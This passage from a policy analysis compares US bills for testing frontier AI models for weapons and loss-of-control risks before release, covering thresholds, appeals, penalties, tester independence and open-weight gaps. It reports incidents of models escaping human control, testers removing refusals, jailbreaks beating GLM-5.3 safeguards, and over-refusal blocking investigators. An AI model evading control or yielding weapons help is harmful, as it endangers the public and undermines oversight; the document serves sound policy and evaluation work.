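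Two of the December proposals would require tests before a model is used internally. Government evaluators would do the testing under the SAFE AI Act, according to Hashim and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would also require tests before use. In September, a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had asked the Senate for examinations both before internal use and before release, mainly because of a series of incidents in which models escaped human control. Terrorists ordinarily have no access to a model during internal use, so the main benefit of an early test against that threat is extra time. Officials could learn what a model can do before anyone has a chance to steal it, and could run slow trials without delaying the launch.

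### What testers may see

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the broadest written list of what testers could get. The energy secretary could request a model's code, training data and weights, along with details of how the developer built and trained it. With the weights, testers could train away a model's refusals and measure its full ability. SecureBio could not do this with GPT-5.5, and the model's refusals spoiled some of SecureBio's results. The bill also requires red teams with expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors".

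Collecting the weights of every leading model in one department would create an attractive target for thieves, and the bill has no rules on how the department should protect the weights. A theft could spread the capabilities that the law is meant to contain. Testers could avoid making copies by working on the developer's premises. Under the November framework, federal examiners would work inside companies, with full access to facilities and models. The framework is patterned on the oversight of big banks and nuclear plants, and on the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories.

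Examiners who work alongside developers can also see how a safeguard develops, rather than only testing the finished version. But they may come to depend on the company's staff for information and start to share their outlook.

Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to give their verification bodies unredacted records and access to staff and systems. A developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly designed to protect its secrets. In its report, the verification body would have to describe any serious limit on its access, so that readers could judge how much weight to give a favourable finding.

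### What result stops a release

The 2024 bill links a test to a decision most directly. Officials would have designed an evaluation of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and a standard way of scoring it. They could have prohibited a model if they found its developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no pass mark. Even if a model did alarmingly well in the department's weapons tests, its developer could still release it after cooperating fully. The bill's sponsors designed the programme to gather evidence for a later law, and the energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules.

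That bill also defines the risk partly by who the attacker is. Testers would study the risk that a foreign adversary, a designated foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government might turn a model into a weapon. This list covers a lone domestic attacker or a criminal gang only if officials read the last category broadly. The 2024 bill avoids the problem by defining the risk by type of weapon, whoever uses it.

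Other proposals define the danger by the size of the harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's reported draft uses almost the same figures, which TechSpot traces to California law. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher, starting at thousands of casualties. But even 50 casualties is well above the toll of the 2001 anthrax letters.

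Testers cannot measure deaths in advance, so someone has to judge whether a test result implies a risk of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The potential harm is 20 times the threshold, but expected deaths rise by one a year. The act does not specify what probability would make such a risk "material", so officials would have to choose one, and companies would probably dispute it.

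A law would also have to specify which threats the tests cover. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act and the 2024 bill also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Leaving out chemical weapons would be a significant gap, because Aum Shinrikyo killed people with chemicals after failing with germs, and written advice may help a chemical attacker more than a biological one.

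Each law also needs a baseline for measuring uplift. The 2024 bill would have compared a new model with what people could do without any covered frontier model. The FRONTIER Act does not count information as uplift if it is publicly accessible in much the same form, unless the source is another AI model that meets the act's broad definition of a foundation model. Under that rule, a company could not defend a new model by pointing out that last year's open-weight model gives the same answers. The rule guards against risk building up gradually from one release to the next, but it could also lead officials to block a model that added almost nothing to what attackers already had.

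The FRONTIER Act also requires, as a general standard, that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore be acceptable at a higher level of risk than a trivial one. Verification bodies would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic, and laboratory tests help little with that comparison.

The burden of proof matters especially when test results are unclear. If the government has to show that a model is dangerous, a model with a result as uncertain as that of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would be released. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, the same result could delay its release until the developer produced better evidence. Such trials are often inconclusive, so who bears the burden could affect more releases than the exact threshold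 does.

### Who decides, and how a developer can appeal

Most of the proposals give the decision to the Commerce Department, but they differ on whether public or private testers should supply the evidence. Under the 2024 bill, an under secretary could have prohibited a release and would have had to explain why. The developer could then have asked for a new review or appealed to the commerce secretary, and the government would have had 90 days to finish either one. The bill provided no special route to a court.

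The FRONTIER Act sets out a much fuller procedure for emergencies:

1. The commerce secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
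3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the secretary can replace it with a final order based on a written finding.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on the basis of new findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

No court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence, and a mistaken order could cost a large company a great deal in lost sales. The judge could overturn the order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful, and would not decide afresh whether the model was dangerous.

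Anthropic's reported draft reverses this sequence. A private evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge before anyone could stop the release. Companies would get stronger protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order. But TechSpot describes no interim order holding the model back while the judge considered the case. The lack of one would matter most for an open-weight model, because a ruling a day after publication would be too late. The bill under negotiation in the Senate falls between the two. It would let the government block a model first and the company then go to federal court.

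The word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act could also cause disputes. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but a test may show that a model would help terrorists make a weapon even though no one knows of an actual plot. Officials could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model is available, while a developer could reply that nothing is about to happen. Legislators could avoid this dispute by letting officials act on a dangerous capability without evidence of a plan to use it.

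The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would each make its own procedure the only one the government could use. The act's restriction expressly binds the president and covers any action taken because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, which they might otherwise do following their June action against Claude Fable 5. Developers would know which rules applied to them, but the government would have no alternative if the new procedure proved too slow.

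### What happens to a developer that disobeys

| Proposal | Fine | Prison |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 bill | Up to $1 million a day | Up to 10 years for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | None |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and verification duties | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | None |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Up to $10 million a day for each violation | Up to 10 years for wilful violations |

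A fine of $1 million a day is a weaker deterrent for larger companies. A developer that only just qualified as very large under the FRONTIER Act would have average revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would take more than a fifth of it. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the fine would take 0.7%, and the company might decide that an early launch was worth the fine. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine but no maximum, so a court could impose more. Prison sentences for executives do not become a weaker deterrent as a company grows.

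Daily fines also work badly for published weights. A developer could stop the fines by taking the files down after one day, while copies continued to circulate. The FRONTIER Act extends an emergency order to modified versions of a blocked model and to later models that developers train largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, so a penalty for an open-weight model protects the public only if it deters the developer before publication.

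Some proposals rely on lawsuits as well. Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The November framework would make companies liable if they knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs. But its liability section concerns AI for military and intelligence missions, so it might not cover a chatbot that helped a terrorist. Under the FRONTIER Act, testers would face little legal risk. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verification body only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, though a body that missed a danger could lose its licence.

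### What the law already requires elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American bills. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. Developers of such models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model for its own evaluation, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

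A code of practice gives more detail on how companies can comply. METR (2025) published a template for company safety policies that draws mainly on the code's safety chapter and partly on Californian law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers that already write such documents for Europe would find part of an American law familiar.

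China's system is closer to a licence in practice. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules deal largely with content, including political material the government wants to suppress. A company could comply without anyone measuring how much its model would help a novice make a weapon.

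California passed the first US state law on frontier models, SB 53, in 2025. It lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three. None makes release depend on a government test. AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because detailed rules would soon be out of date.

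A federal law could replace these state laws or add to them. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The Senate negotiators also considered overriding state laws. ARI's coalition opposed this and asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. By December the coalition's prospects had improved, because none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

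### Which proposals are alive after the November elections

The 2024 bill lapsed when the Congress that received it ended. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse too, so the sponsors of the other bills have only a few weeks left before they must reintroduce them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is formally still pending, but Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks it, recorded no action after the bill was referred to a committee in September 2025. The original FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925, is in a similar position now that Trahan has a new version. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the revised bill.

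The Senate talks seem to have lost momentum. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues considered serious in December came from the talks.

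Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January. Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that let them set the agenda, while Klobuchar will be in the majority. So will Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and the natural candidate to lead it. In October, Cantwell published six principles for governing AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). They include a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

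The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act therefore have the best prospects, although their sponsors will have to introduce them in the new Congress. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in outline on 19 November, has sponsors from both parties. Bipartisan support matters because President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

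Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if Trump signed the act as early as March 2027, routine testing might not begin until September 2028. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, anyone could download the equivalent of today's strongest hacking models more than a year before then.

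## Arguments for and against the state as tester

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models, while the MONITOR Act would leave testing to private bodies. Supporters of state testing argue that governments know more about weapons and terrorists than any company, and have no product to sell. Opponents answer that the agencies are small, secretive and easy for politicians to pressure.

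### What governments know and can handle

To find out whether a model could help terrorists, a tester has to know what usually makes their plots fail. Intelligence agencies know about plots that never became public, and weapons scientists know which published methods work. A tester who relies on open sources may ask about steps that most groups could manage without help and leave out the one that stops them.

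Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest that a small group of intelligence staff help improve the tests, while outside institutions such as RAND, which has done classified research for decades, carry them out. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. Under their proposal, secret knowledge is a good reason for the state to take part, but not for it to run all the tests itself. Secrecy would still limit who else could run them. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests.

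Governments are also better placed to handle dangerous results. In May 2026, UK AISI staff got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax while a New York Times reporter watched, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). To judge whether such an answer would work, a government scientist can compare it with classified records in a secure building. A private tester who checked and corrected it would be producing a dangerous document, probably with less legal protection. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that any tester with early access to every leading model, including a government laboratory, would attract spies.

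### Whose interests the tester serves

A government doesn't earn money when a model goes on sale, but a private tester might do so indirectly if developers pay its fees. Nguyen and colleagues compare such testers with credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

However, governments have other interests that could conflict with their role as testers. CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department because that purpose could conflict with safety. In August, the British government was studying how much its economy would suffer without access to American frontier models, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants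 a ‘DMV for AI.’* A government that fears losing access to a model may hesitate to anger the company that makes it.

A single state tester could also hold every company to the same standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of how the group's proposed law would work, has specialists test for the same type of danger at every developer. They could then tell whether one model was unusually risky, which they couldn't do if they had seen only that company's models. But a single tester would repeat any mistake in its method with every model, and there would be no rival tester who might notice it.

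The last argument for state testing is that some developers would not volunteer. At present, testers see what each company agrees to show them, one release at a time. Meta was not among the five companies that had testing agreements with CAISI by May. A legal duty to undergo testing would solve this problem, but it would work equally well with licensed private testers, so the argument supports compulsory testing rather than state testing in particular.

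### Amodei's proposal and the charge that it protects large companies

The best-known plan for compulsory testing comes from Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies it would cover. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model or reverse its release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could be civil servants or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

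Anthropic previously supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought the risks were too unclear to write good rules, but that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities have since removed that doubt.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer they evaluate. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

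The heads of the other leading companies also want outside testing but disagree about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours a body like FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. The new body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries. Khan points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal could not block a release.

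David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to hold back its competitors. Sacks argues that only Anthropic could easily comply with such strict rules. He also argues that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that issue American driving licences, would create long queues and put the United States behind China. Amodei replies that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies and are meant to slow the leading developers while helping their competitors.

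The exemption answers much of the objection about cost. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success would cost about $8 million, or 0.8% of a $1 billion annual research budget. Delay could matter more, because a newcomer might depend on its first large model for most of its income, while an established company could keep selling its old models during the test. Axios adds that the largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

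Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. If a hosted model does badly in a test, its developer can tighten the filters, but a developer who publishes the weights cannot rely on filters. The same model might therefore pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* treats restrictions on open models as a central part of Amodei's plan. Such restrictions would protect Anthropic from free competitors whatever Amodei intended, but the threat of terrorism is also a reason for them. Amodei says he wants rules that allow open weights while addressing their particular risks.

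### Whether the agencies have enough people and money

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million in 2026 including a loan | Roughly $80–90 million, judging by two press comparisons |
| Staff | Probably a few dozen | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Proposed or announced increase | To $27 million in 2027, if Congress agrees | A further £120 million ($161 million) |
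| Ordinary pay ceiling | About $195,000 | £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders |

CAISI is very small for the main testing body of the country that makes most of the leading models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. Transformer, which also counts CAISI's share of a government technology loan, reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The figures for British technical staff come from AISI. New British funding was part of a package the government announced in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

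The think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee would cost CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contracts. IFP thinks CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter, to do everything the administration has asked of it.

Low pay is harder to fix than a small budget. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, roughly five times the usual maximum salary at UK AISI or CAISI. Governments can still hire some of these people. Many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, and Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the best in Washington. But an agency that relies on people accepting such a large pay cut may struggle to hire enough of them if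 the law requires it to test every frontier model.

Understaffing could cause the queues that Sacks predicts. If an agency has one team that needs 30 days for each model, and developers submit 15 models a year, the team can test about 12 of them. After a year, about three models will be waiting, and the next developer to submit one will wait about 90 days for testing to begin. A second team would prevent the backlog, so the queue would result from the agency's budget, not from state testing itself. A well-funded state tester can be fast. UK AISI, for example, published its results on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

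In Americans for Responsible Innovation's scenario, a developer can go ahead if testers find nothing within 30 days, and testers need a good reason to get more time. This deadline protects companies from endless delay. But if the agency is short of staff, some models could pass because nobody had finished examining them.

Spending more has some political support. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and give it a permanent legal basis. Committee rules prevented lawmakers from proposing a larger sum.

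### Secret rules and the NSA's two roles

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its testing framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had shown it to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can prepare its models and paperwork, while a start-up may not know whether the rules cover its model. The government could remove this advantage by publishing the rules for taking part and keeping only the test questions secret.

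Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, especially since the NSA's director both sets and applies the cyber threshold. In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centres should act as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are independent organisations that work almost entirely for the government. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do for cloud computing services that outside assessors have checked.

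Under this plan, people with the right expertise could catch an error without their employer losing a sale. The plan would provide less independence from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work. The public still couldn't check the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists does, though, want NIST to publish the criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, which would make it harder for officials to favour particular companies.

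The NSA's own hacking gives it a further conflict of interest. If a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software during a test, the agency would have reason both to get the flaw fixed and to keep it secret for its own use. Such secrets can leak, and the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used a leaked hacking tool widely attributed to the NSA.

Excluding the NSA would weaken testing, since few organisations know as much about breaking into networks. It could instead supply tests and expertise while another body made the decision. Britain has a similar arrangement, in which UK AISI runs its own cyber tests with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The separation is incomplete, because the institute's interim director came from GCHQ.

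### Political control

The events of June 2026 support the fear that politics will decide which models reach the market. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested Claude Fable 5 a few days before the government's export controls forced it offline, but the tests had little influence. The outcome depended on a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also played only a peripheral role in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

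CAISI has since lost more of its independence. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has also been running CAISI. By November the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had informally asked the centre's staff to report to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but influence would be of limited use if nobody trusted the findings.

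This happened to a body with no power to block a release. Companies and politicians would have even more reason to pressure a body that had that power. Making it a formally independent agency would not prevent such pressure, because the president can now dismiss the heads of these agencies at will. Thomas therefore prefers a private rule-making body whose board the president could not dismiss, although a government agency would still supervise it.

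Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to treat equally capable models alike and ask a court to impose any penalty. It might also need specific grounds to act, such as an evaluator's finding of significant risk, rather than relying on its own view of the danger. This last restriction would prevent some abuses but remove one of the main advantages of state testing. If intelligence officers had secret evidence of a danger that the private evaluator had missed, the agency might be unable to act.

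### Free speech

American courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A law requiring developers to get approval before publishing a model's weights would probably face a challenge on the same grounds.

The nearest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules restricted protected speech. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court reached a new decision, so the precedent is weak.

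Weights are also less like speech than software code is, because programmers read code to understand a method, while people download weights mainly to run the model. The government could argue that it was regulating what a product does. It might also cite a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

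A court would consider the law's procedure as well as the danger. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to go to court promptly and prove that a film deserved a ban. A law that required officials to persuade a judge before blocking a model would be easier to defend than one that let them hold it back for weeks before going to court. The constitutional risk is greatest when the law restricts open weights.

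### Three ways to organise the testing

| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Has classified knowledge but cannot match industry pay | Takes no money from developers but is open to political pressure | Fast if well staffed | Can protect dangerous findings, but outsiders may be unable to check its work |
| Licensed private testers under a regulator | Can pay high salaries but may lack cleared staff | Further from politicians but may depend on developers' money | Several can work at once | Can often publish more, but more organisations hold dangerous findings |
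| Resident examiners | Know the company well but need specialists for weapons tests | May start to see things the company's way | Can notice problems before a model is finished | See many company secrets, while the public sees little |

Licensed private testers seem strongest on pay and speed. Thomas argues that Congress has never let ordinary civil servants earn $1 million, but has repeatedly created industry-funded bodies that can hire experts. In July the White House was considering a body like FINRA that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Thomas objects that the commission has neither the technical knowledge nor the clearances to assess cyber or biological threats, and would build the supervisor around CAISI instead.

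Public trust in such a body would depend partly on who funds it. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that no single AI developer could threaten to withdraw its share. Thomas also wants public members to hold a majority on the board, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest too. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for setting the standards. They also propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous abilities. This would let the public judge the results without giving attackers a guide.

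Resident examiners watch the company as well as its models. Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff and use their judgement about when to step in. Such discretion suits a field that changes too fast for detailed rules, but it also lets officials be arbitrary or too friendly to the company, especially if they hope for a better-paid job there. Leicht argues in *Send Them In* that the best moment to intervene may come long before release, when a company decides how to train a model. To intervene that early, supervisors need more than an office in the building, and *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* stresses that they also need broad rights to information and long experience of one company.

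Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a scenario that combines examiners with a government laboratory. At each major developer, 10 to 12 examiners work permanently. They would notice, for example, if a safety test that used to take six weeks now took two. Before the developer's staff use a new model, a separate team from a national laboratory tests a version without safeguards, using questions the developer has never seen.

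Against terrorism, this combination has a clear advantage over private testers alone, because chemical and biological tests depend most on classified knowledge, which the laboratory would have. Private firms such as Irregular already test models' hacking skills, so a regulator could leave more of that work to them. However, supervising the scenario's 12 companies would take 120 to 144 examiners. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, they would cost $42–50 million a year, more than four times what Congress now gives CAISI, and that excludes the laboratory's testing.

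## What testing before release could miss

Testing before release can keep a dangerous capability from attackers only if they cannot get it another way. Even if Congress gave examiners everything they asked for and the examiners judged every American model correctly, a terrorist group might still get similar help from a downloaded Chinese model, a stolen copy of a model, or a small biology tool that nobody was required to test.

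| Route to the capability | Does a test before release lie on it? | Proposed remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model whose safeguards fail | Yes, but safeguards can change after the test | Test again after release and report failures | Someone has to notice the failure |
| Open-weight model | Yes, if the law covers the developer | Hold back the weights of dangerous models | Defenders and researchers lose a useful tool |
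| Model from a country without the duty | No | Test it once it is public, and seek common rules | Testers can warn people but cannot withdraw the model |
| Stolen weights | No, though a test can show which models need most protection | Better security at developers | Few companies could keep out a major state |
| Model improved after its test | Only for the earlier version | Test again after major changes | The duty does not bind strangers who alter a downloaded copy |
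| Model below the legal threshold | No | Quick tests for smaller models and developers | Many more developers face the cost |
| Specialised biology tool | Usually not | Remove dangerous training data and test the tool separately | Some of the removed knowledge may persist |

### Hosted models whose safeguards fail

A hosted model does go through the test, but its safeguards may be weak or may change later. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* offers the broadest comparison of safeguards. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology questions that 15 specialists wrote by hand. Of these, 249 ask for the most dangerous information, which SecureBio thinks a model shouldn't give to anyone. Another 149 concern research that people could misuse, which a model should discuss only with vetted scientists. The other 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects.

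SecureBio tested the questions on 52 models from ten developers, dating from 2022 to 2026. The share of dangerous questions that a model refused ranged from under 10% to almost all. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the lowest score was 75%. The harmless questions that cautious models refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects. A developer can therefore make a model much safer without making it useless to biologists.

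The scores also changed while SecureBio was finishing the work. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came to refuse almost 30% more of the dangerous questions because Google had added a filter to the service. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A test result from the month before launch may not reflect the safeguards in place six months later.

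BioTIER measures only whether a model refuses a plain question. SecureBio has not yet tested the models against people trying to get past their safeguards, and it does not grade the quality of the answers. A model that gives a wrong and useless answer to a dangerous question therefore scores as badly as one that gives a correct answer. The questions are all in English and leave out chemical weapons.

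Such tests are fairly easy to repeat, because anyone with an account can question a public model without its developer's permission. SecureBio plans to update its results regularly. Real failures are harder to learn about, even with the warning system the Super Intelligence Force is building, because a successful attacker has no reason to mention what the chatbot said.

### Models that anyone can download

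No open-weight model in SecureBio's comparison refused even half of the dangerous questions. A higher refusal rate would be only slightly more reassuring, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. For open-weight models, BioTIER mainly shows how little effort an attacker needs to get answers.

CAISI reached a similar view of a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI did not test copies with the refusals removed, so it regards these results as a lower limit on how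 easily people could misuse the model.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, caused more alarm. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that simple methods got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs some caution. Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra and had no product in the comparison, found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

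Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a gift to defenders but acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. The claim about defenders has some support. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models. Leading American models had not been able to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder.

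People disagree about whether defenders can use such models as quickly as attackers can. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is stronger when one company can repair the software for everybody than when each organisation has to install the repairs itself.

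The White House framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, and stricter measures have not won enough support. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open models during the summer and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open models and cites uses such as an app that lets East African farmers diagnose a diseased cassava leaf without an internet connection. A small model like that poses no obvious danger, and a rule limited to models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities would not restrict it.

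### Models from countries without the duty

An American law would not make a Chinese company submit its models before release. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models. If one of them held back a dangerous model, a terrorist group could wait for another to release a similar one.

American officials can still test these models, usually once they are public. Despite the reported pause in its publications in June, CAISI issued assessments of three Chinese models between July and September. The first, on GLM-5.2, came out 22 days after the model did. In the last, published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

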